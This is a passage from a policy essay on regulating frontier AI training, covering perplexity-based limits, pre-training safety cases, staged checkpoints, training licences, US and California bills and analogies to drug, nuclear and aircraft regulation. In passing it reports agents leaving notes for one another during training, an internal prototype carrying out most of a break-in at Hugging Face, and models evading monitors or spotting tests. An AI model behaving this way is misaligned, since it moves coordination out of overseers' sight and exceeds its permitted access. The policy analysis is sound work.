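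Reinforcement learning and tools make forecasts even less reliable. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress came entirely from later training. Even a perfect forecast of GPT-4o's loss would not have predicted any of that progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time developers scaled up reinforcement learning and inference. The exception was a coding test that gives models no external tools and only five attempts. A forecast therefore has to specify the tools and the number of attempts, and the developer can change both after training.

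Reinforcement learning also has some regularities. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours and predicted the second half well. But they needed half the run to make the prediction, and they measured success on problems like those in the training set.

### OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

In late 2026, the two leading American laboratories argued publicly about whether loss could serve as a limit on development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, began the exchange on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published the company's own losses, although he knew this would help competitors, and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He argues that training is essentially a search for better ways to compress data, which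 is equivalent to predicting it, and that most surprising new abilities come from progress in compression. In a companion essay, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

The figures cover 13 models and come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI also associates losses below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that an unreleased model has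 reached 0.732. The typical probability that a model gave the right token rose modestly, from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4, 47% at a loss of 0.76 and 48% at 0.732.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. He does not propose a number for the first limit.

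Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold accounts for better algorithms, because they lower the loss. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but any improvement in their ability to predict text would still have lowered their loss. A developer can also forecast the loss before training and monitor it during the run.

When models will reach a given loss is less certain. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer rate, but almost a year and a half at the older one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a suspicion that the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, since its test text is small.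 He doubts this but accepts that it is possible. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 25%. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss on the word is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, its average loss per token is 0.69, although it has predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that it was easy to adjust for this. Developers could, for example, divide the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also have to use the same test text and keep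 it out of their training data.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. He welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

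| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan's own company calculated the scores, but the point doesn't depend on them. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

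Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), they could adjust training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. For instance, a developer might leave out text that resembles the test and add it in later training. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy. An official would probably need access to the training records to notice it.

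The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's related worry that companies could spend a pause in pre-training looking for better ways to train, and might then exceed the limit by a wide margin as soon as it rose.

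Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. These measures indicate danger better than loss does. However, the first two require a trained model, so they can help a company or regulator decide how to use the model but not whether to begin training it.

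Kaplan also writes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. This suggests a more limited role for Pachocki's measure in regulation. A forecast of very low loss would be a good reason to examine a planned run closely, whatever its FLOP count, but a forecast of higher loss should never exempt a run from examination.

Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue after a pause. Neither proposal answers this objection, which also applies to any rule that makes training conditional on proof of safety.

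### What a safety case could contain before training

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could eventually require a safety case before each frontier training run, as they do for nuclear power plants. The safety case would describe the model's expected abilities and risks, security arrangements and testing plans, and independent assessors could comment on it. The paper also notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A safety case written before training would therefore combine evidence with promises, and should distinguish the two.

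| Part of the safety case | What the developer would write | What supports it before training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | A range, with the results of smaller runs | Good evidence, which an assessor can recalculate |
| Predicted abilities | A range for each dangerous ability, with stated tools and number of attempts | Weak evidence from smaller and earlier models |
| Forecasting record | What the developer predicted for its last models and how they turned out | Good evidence |
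| Security and monitoring | Results of trial attacks on the systems it will use | Good evidence for current models, less for a more capable one |
| Tests during training | Which tests, at which points, and who will run them | A promise |
| Conditions for stopping | Which results would halt the run, and who decides | A promise |
| Later training and tools | Planned reinforcement learning, internet access and software | A promise |

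A company's forecasting record is probably the most useful of these and would take almost no effort to provide. If its last three forecasts of hacking ability were off by ten points on average, a range of two points either way for the next model is not credible. A new developer with no record should have to give wider ranges.

Small trial models are least useful for predicting the abilities that matter most. If every trial model fails every attempt at a difficult cyberattack, their scores are all zero, and no formula can predict from them when larger models will start to succeed. Developers can partly solve this by breaking the attack into steps and measuring how many a small model completes. Because developers can choose which trial runs to report, a regulator should ask for all of them.

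The ranges would make the conditions for stopping more precise. Suppose a developer expects its model to complete 30 to 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the model completes 60% halfway through training, the developer should stop and find out why, even if 60% is not dangerous, because its understanding of the model was wrong. Belfield similarly writes that scaling laws are not an exact science and that companies should watch for surprises during training.

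A developer's promise to stop training doesn't guarantee that it will, but a specific promise can be checked. If the safety case says that a named executive must halt the run within a day of a certain result, an inspector can later establish whether that happened. "We will take appropriate action" is too vague to check.

### Checkpoints instead of a single decision

A regulator with the power to approve training could decide once, before the run starts, or at several points during it. Suppose a developer's largest trial model took 10^24 FLOP and the planned run will take 10^26. To approve the whole run in advance, the regulator must trust a forecast across a hundredfold increase in computation and then guess what later training will add. If the developer must instead stop for approval each time the computation doubles, the regulator only has to assume that the model will not go from safe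 to dangerous within one doubling, which may be false but is much easier to believe.

On the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP on day 3, 2 × 10^25 on day 6, 4 × 10^25 on day 12 and 8 × 10^25 on day 23, and would end on day 29. Checkpoints at equal time intervals would be less useful, because most of the doublings come early.

At two dollars per chip-hour, halting the cluster costs 4.8 million dollars a day, so pausing for five days at each of four checkpoints would add 96 million to a run that costs about 140 million. It makes more sense to let the run continue while testers examine a copy, as long as nobody uses the model and its weights stay secure. Testers would then have only three days for the first tests before the next checkpoint, so those tests would have to be mostly automatic, like the lighter tests in the EU's code of practice. Trials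 with novices take far longer and would have to wait until pre-training ends.

Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model noticeably, so a copy taken halfway through looks weaker than it could easily become. Before the copy is tested, the developer would also have to run a quick version of this final phase on it and add some reinforcement learning. Otherwise the regulator might approve the next stage based on results that understate the model's abilities.

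The most valuable checkpoints probably come after pre-training, when the model exists and many of its abilities can be measured. They would come before large-scale reinforcement learning, before agents get access to the internet, and before staff start using the model for their own work. In May 2026, a checkpoint during reinforcement learning could have required OpenAI to explain, before letting its agents continue, why they were leaving notes for one another.

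Staged approval still relies on tests, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested as their training loss falls. A reassuring result late in a run may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the same result earlier, so later approvals should depend more on security and monitoring. By the last checkpoint, the developer will also have spent most of the run's budget and will be keen to argue that a bad result is harmless, so it should agree with the regulator before training which results would stop the run.

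## How would a licence to train work?

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a way to introduce this requirement in three steps. Developers would first give notice of planned runs, then be required to assess the risks, and eventually need approval for each run, as is already the case for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A company could start a run only if it satisfied regulators that the risks were low enough.

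The last step adds little paperwork, but a company has to wait when its answers worry officials. Belfield's sequence makes sense because officials would have read several years of filings before they had to refuse anyone. But he doesn't specify what should trigger the move from one step to the next, and a legislature that waits for proof of serious harm may get it too late.

### A company, a model or a stage

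A licence could cover a whole company, a single model or one stage of the work. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes three stages: assembling the computing cluster, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another before giving customers access.

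| Type of licence | What officials examine | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Security, staff and procedures, every few years | Covers experiments and internal use as well as large runs | Tells officials little about an unusually risky run |
| Model | The plan for one model, from data to release | Conditions can fit the project | Officials decide before most of the evidence exists |
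| Stage | The cluster, then the training, then the release | Each decision rests on newer evidence | More applications, and more places to get stuck |

Smith also considers requiring a licence only for release, and refusing it to developers that trained their models unsafely. Officials would then not have to decide anything before training. But the penalty would come only after the danger had passed or caused harm, and it would not affect a company that never meant to release its model. OpenAI never meant to release the internal prototype that did most of the Hugging Face break-in.

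A company licence combined with separate approval for unusual training runs would probably work best. A licensed company could start a routine run after a short notice period. It would need approval for a run that, say, used more than four times as much computation as the company's last run or gave agents a new kind of access to the internet.

Smith warns that excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. A company licence carries this risk more than the other types, because newcomers lack the record that established laboratories can point to. The cost of applying would also weigh more heavily on smaller training runs. A five-million-dollar application would add less than 4% to the cost of a 140-million-dollar run of 10^26 FLOP, but more than a third to that of a 14-million-dollar run of 10^25 FLOP. Setting a higher threshold for licences than for notices removes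 most of that problem. The law could also leave the number of licences unlimited and give competitors no right to intervene in an application. A newcomer would still spend longer than Google proving that its systems are secure, which is reasonable if it has only just built them.

### Three bills in Congress

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to test whether the model could help people create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, using an evaluation that the office designed. The office could then have reviewed the results and prohibited the release. Anyone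 who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

Romney's bill also dealt with training, since it counted anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer. Developers would have had to follow federal standards on cybersecurity and on testing during development, but officials could not have refused them permission to start training. The bill defined a covered model as one accessible to users in the United States, so a company could have argued that the standards did not apply to a model nobody could use yet.

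The power over release also had a gap. Romney's bill prohibited releasing a model only once the office had banned it, and the office had 90 days to decide. A developer could therefore have sent its notice and released the model the next day, unless the Commerce Department had used its power over timelines to require a wait. Internal use would have needed no review, because the bill defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody.

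Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced models in a 2023 framework, which Smith mentions. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) does not go as far. The Energy Department would run a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least a million dollars a day. The bill does not require a model to meet the programme's criteria before release, although PYMNTS reported that it does. A developer that took part could therefore release its model the day after receiving an alarming report.

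The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not require approval for training either, but it could lead to such a requirement. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that included licensing requirements based on the test results. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomes the plan as a way to make Congress act. The bill is close to Belfield's gradual approach, which gathers evidence before requiring permission. The bill's fixed threshold is a bigger problem now than when the senators wrote it, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it. Changing the threshold would take a joint resolution of Congress.

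The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

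The charter would be a licence for the company, and the final approval would be a licence for release. Neither Stan nor Roll Call mentions a power to reject the plan for a particular model. Without that power, a chartered company could start training once it had filed its plan, and the bill would reach only the second of Belfield's three steps.

The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, so its definition of the term affects which models the department could approve. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Stan reports a narrower definition in the bill's text, under which a system must beat humans in most domains. Today's best models arguably already meet the broader definition. Roll Call adds that the bill would ban systems with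 "precursor" abilities such as deceiving humans. Current models can already deceive humans, so on a strict reading the department could approve few frontier models.

Tying the end of the pause to staffing is also risky. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who opposed it would have a reason to fill them quickly with anyone available. A fixed end date, which Congress could extend, would be safer.

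The bill's two sponsors propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

| Bill | Condition for training | Condition for release |
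|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Meet security and testing standards; no approval | Test the model and notify the government, which may prohibit release |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Take part in the testing programme; no approval | Take part in the programme; no need to pass |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Wait for the pause to end, then hold a charter and submit a plan | Government approval |

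Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The objection has some merit, because work would stop in the United States while Chinese laboratories continued. The bill directs the government to seek agreements abroad, but the pause would begin before any were in place.

The objection is weaker against a licence that takes two months. Few companies would leave the country to avoid that wait, and moving a cluster of 100,000 chips is slow and expensive. Belfield suggests allowing only companies that comply to access advanced chips, which is feasible because only one to three companies worldwide control many steps in the supply chain. Congress could also cover runs that American companies conduct abroad. Foreign laboratories with their own chips would remain outside the system,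 so the objection becomes stronger the longer a licence delays American companies.

### An application from filing to decision

Suppose a developer wants to start a 10^26 FLOP training run on 1 June, using the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples. None of the three bills sets out a procedure for approving the run, but a workable one might go as follows.

On 1 March, the company that will train the model and hold its weights files an application signed by a responsible executive. If another company owns the data centre, that company files its own statement about the site. The application contains the register entry for the run and a safety case with forecasts, results of security tests and conditions for stopping. Federal law already allows up to five years in prison for knowingly making a false statement to the government about something that matters to its decision.

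The regulator has ten days to decide whether the file is complete. This step needs its own deadline. Under Romney's bill, the 90-day review period would have begun only when the under secretary accepted the developer's notice, and the bill set no deadline for that decision.

A 60-day review begins on 11 March. Officials recalculate the loss forecast from the company's smaller runs, compare the declared computation with the number of chips, and ask the company about any discrepancies. Outside specialists test whether an agent could evade the monitoring system. In late April, the regulator sends the company a draft decision so that it can correct mistakes. By 10 May, three weeks before the planned start, the regulator must approve the run, approve it with conditions, approve it only up to the first checkpoint, or refuse it and give reasons.

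The hardest part of the law to write is the standard for deciding whether to approve a training run. A good standard would require the company to show in advance that thieves are unlikely to get the weights, that staff would notice dangerous behaviour during the run, and that someone has the authority and the technical means to stop it. Officials could never approve a run if they had to be sure that the model would be safe, because nobody can forecast dangerous abilities that well. But if they could check only whether the company had followed its own safety framework, they could hardly ever refuse.

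The law must also specify who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The company should carry the burden of proof on security, monitoring and the means to stop, since it has the relevant information. Officials who want to refuse a licence because they expect the model itself to be too dangerous should have to show why, for instance with results from the company's trial models. Janků, who wants safety guarantees before development, would put that burden on the company too. No company could meet it at present, so the licence would amount to a ban. Sanders and Casar, by contrast, openly want a ban.

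A licensing scheme needs a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. If applications are then refused by default, an understaffed office can stop the industry by doing nothing, while approval by default favours the companies with the longest and most confusing applications. A reasonable compromise would let the run begin on standard conditions but only continue to the first checkpoint, which gives the regulator a reason to decide on time without giving up control.

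The review would delay the company much less than its length suggests. Leaving the cluster idle for 60 days would cost 288 million dollars, about twice the price of the run, but the chips can serve customers or run experiments in the meantime. Companies also plan large runs months ahead, so officials can do most of their work while the company finishes preparing. The delay would hurt most when a company made an unexpected discovery and wanted to use it immediately. The regulator could review a run faster if it differs from an approved one in only a few respects.

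The licence would control training mainly through its conditions. The regulator might approve a training run of up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, forbid the company from giving agents internet access until it has tested their isolation, and require approval before staff use the model to help build the next one. It could also require a level of security. Belfield cites a scale from the think tank RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. When he wrote, no company had reached SL3, the level likely to stop cybercrime groups and insiders. Requiring SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, would therefore have stopped every company. The regulator could instead require SL3 by a fixed date and higher levels as models improve.

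Suppose monitoring shows, twelve days into the run, that agents are leaving notes for one another. If the company doesn't stop the run, the regulator needs to be able to suspend the licence within hours. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, normally requires written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency suspends a licence, but it makes exceptions for wilful violations and for public safety. The company would save the half-trained model and could resume training later, so it would lose time and money in a mistaken suspension but not the work already done. Because those losses would grow quickly, an official who had no part in the suspension should review it within about a week.

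Appeals also have to be fast. Under Romney's bill, a developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the commerce secretary. Each of the three stages could have taken 90 days, so a final answer could have taken nine months. A model could be commercially obsolete by then, so even a developer with a strong case might have given up. For a training licence, the regulator could allow 30 days for an internal appeal, after which the company could go to court.

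### Drug trials, reactors and aircraft

The closest match to the timetable above is the process for getting permission to test a new drug on people. A company sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan, and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can stop a trial if it would expose people to "an unreasonable and significant risk", or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. The agency doesn't require proof that the drug is safe in humans, because the trial is meant to test that.

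Results from animal tests can mislead in the same way as results from small trial models. In 2006, six healthy men in London suffered multiple organ failure after taking TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at about a five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals. The researchers had given it to all six within a couple of hours. In response, European regulators advised companies to treat the first volunteers one at a time, much like adding a checkpoint early in a training run. The comparison fails on who bears the risk, because the people a stolen or escaped model might harm, unlike the few dozen volunteers in early drug trials, have not consented to it.

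Nuclear licensing deals better with decisions made before the evidence is complete. Under the traditional US procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. It can get the permit before the design is finished if it identifies the open safety questions and has a research programme to answer them. In 1961, the Supreme Court upheld this approach for Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, the pressure to let it operate would be hard to resist. Part of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, three years after the reactor started up, though nobody was hurt.

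Douglas's worry applies at least as strongly to an AI developer that has paid for a training run and wants approval to release the model. But approval to build matters more for AI than for a reactor, because a model becomes more capable, and possibly more dangerous, throughout training, whereas a reactor under construction contains no fuel and can't melt down. The timescales also differ. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited almost four years for its licence, while the training run in the example takes 29 days.

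Aircraft regulators separate permission to test from permission to sell. A manufacturer can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate, but it needs a type certificate for the finished design, and each aircraft it sells needs its own certificate. The design must meet detailed rules, such as that a wing must generally withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. AI has no comparable number for how much monitoring is enough, or for how far a model's ability to deceive may exceed its developer's ability to detect it. An AI regulator could copy the sequence of certificates now, but it would have to rely much more on judgement.

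### Staff and capture

Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator depending on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do everything itself. Boeing did not make clear to the agency how powerful a new flight control system had become. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A congressional inquiry blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight.

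An AI regulator would be even more exposed because, as Smith notes, expertise in machine learning is concentrated in companies and universities. Romney's bill would have let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on recruitment and pay. At least eight other federal bodies would have helped to coordinate its work, and each would have lent it one or more employees for at least a year. The bill would have authorised 50 million dollars, roughly a third of the price of one training run of 10^26 FLOP. That might pay for a small expert team, but not for much computing power to repeat the companies' experiments.

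The choice of agency would affect what expertise the regulator starts with. Smith points to the Commerce Department's experience with export controls and AI reporting, and to the Energy Department's national laboratories, supercomputers and familiarity with nuclear secrets. Romney chose Commerce, Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and Sanders and Casar want a new department. A new department could concentrate on AI, but it would take longest to set up. The Energy Department seems the best place to start, because a regulator checking technical claims needs engineers first.

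Hiring more staff would not by itself prevent capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. Officials may hope for jobs at the companies they regulate, and they may come to share those companies' assumptions. Congress could bar senior staff from joining a licence holder for two years after they leave, have a second team review a sample of approvals, and require the regulator to publish its reasons with sensitive details removed. Congress could also fund the regulator through a levy on all large developers, so that its budget doesn't depend on how many applications it approves. These measures would reduce the risk without eliminating it, and the two-year bar would make recruitment harder.

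The opposite danger is political misuse. An official who can hold up a billion-dollar project can demand favours that have nothing to do with safety, such as changes to the answers voters get from a model. This is a stronger objection to licensing than paperwork or delay, and the best protection is to limit officials to a short list of lawful grounds for refusing a licence.

### Free speech and code

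The US Constitution may require such a list anyway. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that treated publishing encryption software online as an export and required a licence for it. A federal appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. In 2000, another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed more room to regulate what the code does when a computer runs it.

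Training is easier to regulate than publishing code. A law that requires a licence for training runs of more than 10^26 operations applies to a physical activity, regardless of what the model will write or what its developer believes. Researchers would remain free to publish their algorithms and discuss their results. A company could reply that training a model is a necessary step in creating expression, as operating a printing press is, and courts have not settled the question for AI. This argument would be stronger against a licence to publish weights, especially if the developer wants anyone to be able to study them.

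The outcome of such a case could depend on why the government refused the licence. Refusing it because the weights are poorly protected has nothing to do with speech. Refusing it because the model might explain how to make a pathogen does concern the content of the model's answers, but the government has a very strong interest in preventing that harm. Refusing it because of the model's political opinions would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

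Courts would also consider the licensing procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and bear the burden of proof there. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it did not demand all of this from a permit system that ignored the content of speech, but still required clear standards and access to the courts. The 60-day procedure described above would have a fair chance of being upheld under *Thomas*. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would be more vulnerable, because it has no end date and gives an individual company no way to show that its project is safe.

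### What existing US powers could do

Without a new law, the federal government could collect most of the information a licence application would contain, but it probably could not create a general training licence. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on planned training runs. The Act also lets the president make companies fill government orders first and allocate materials and facilities for national defence. A president might try to use the allocation power to keep chips from an unapproved run. Courts would probably ask whether Congress had clearly authorised this, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) when an agency claimed sweeping power over electricity generation.

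Export controls are stronger. In 2026, an order under them led Anthropic to shut down its frontier models for nineteen days. The controls can also cover technology that a company shares with foreign nationals inside the United States, so an order that barred foreign employees from working on a new model could seriously disrupt a laboratory with an international staff. But the law is about exports, so it would not stop a company from training a model in the United States with American staff and no foreign customers.

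The government can also set conditions when it buys AI. A purchasing rule could require suppliers to submit their training plans for review, and companies that wanted military contracts might accept it, but a developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that has deceived the public about its safety practices, but this power would not let anyone decide beforehand whether training could go ahead.

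Existing export control powers may also give companies that oppose a training licence a reason to reconsider. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on hearings and court review, so a company may have fewer ways to challenge an export order than it would have to challenge a decision under a licensing law with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal.

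## How could the law limit the pace of development?

A training licence controls whether a run may start, but not how soon the next one follows. This became a separate concern in 2026 because companies increasingly used each new model to help build its successor.

A company can use one model to help develop the next by having it write training code, run small experiments, generate training data and look for mistakes in the results. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI does so much of the work that each generation arrives faster than the last. A law that treats use and development as separate stages fits this practice poorly, because the company is doing both at once. The date when its researchers get access to a new model may affect the next model more than anything in the plan the company later files.

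Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each model doubles the speed of the company's research. The next three would take six months, three months and about six weeks. A regulator that needed 60 days for each application would take longer to review the last of these than the company took to build it. Real research may speed up much less, since experiments need chips as well as ideas.

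In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing it. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already dissented. Cappelletti reported that President Trump resisted the calls for more oversight. The most detailed bill on the pace of AI development came from a state.

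### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Two days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an analysis of the bill. They want it to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise.

The bill would cover only developers that meet both the 10^25 FLOP test and the billion-dollar spending test, which counts staff pay as well as computing power. Becker said the bill would cover five laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

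SB 27's first limit caps the share of a company's computing power that may go to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that spends about 66% of its computing power on making models more capable. Under a 15% cap, the company would have to move roughly half of all its chips to other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

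A percentage cap lowers the amount of research computing without stopping its growth. If the example company doubled its total computing power every six months, its research computing would return to its old level in about 13 months. To hold research computing at the reduced level, the state would have to cut the percentage by about 29% every quarter, from 15% to 10.6% and then to 7.5%.

The second limit is a waiting period that runs from the developer's last change to a frontier model's weights. During this period, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. Because any change to the weights restarts the waiting period, a company that updates its model every week would probably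 keep an unchanged copy for its researchers. The waiting period would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because that happened during evaluation, which the rule allows.

Developers would also have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" that describe their models' abilities, show how they divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and customers, and include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could also set a minimum share of computing power for safety and limit the rate of progress in other ways. According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the bill, the limits could extend to an absolute ceiling on capability. Before imposing limits, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according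 to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

| Provision | Starts | What the bill leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on research computing | 1 April 2027 | The maximum percentage |
| Waiting period | 1 April 2027 | Its length |
| Wider powers for the Office of Emergency Services | July 2027 | Nothing; the office would choose the limits |
| Independent verification of the monthly reports | 1 October 2028 | Nothing |
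| Fines per violation per day | With the duties they enforce | The percentage of global revenue, if this exceeds 1 million dollars |

The bill's effect would depend on the numbers filled in for its blanks. A 60% cap would barely affect the example company, while a 15% cap would change it drastically. The size of the fines matters almost as much. Renting 100,000 chips costs about $4.8 million a day, so a company that exceeded the cap by that many chips could treat a fine of $1 million a day as a small added expense. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the bill, could also ask a court to order the company to stop. The bill has no criminal penalties.

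California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and the state's laws normally take effect the following January. To take effect as soon as April, SB 27 would need an urgency clause, a two-thirds vote in both houses and the signature of the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra. Legislators could also choose SB 11, a harsher bill that Mowshowitz describes as an outright moratorium. The December package's moratorium on self-improving AI would be temporary, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

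### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's own limits

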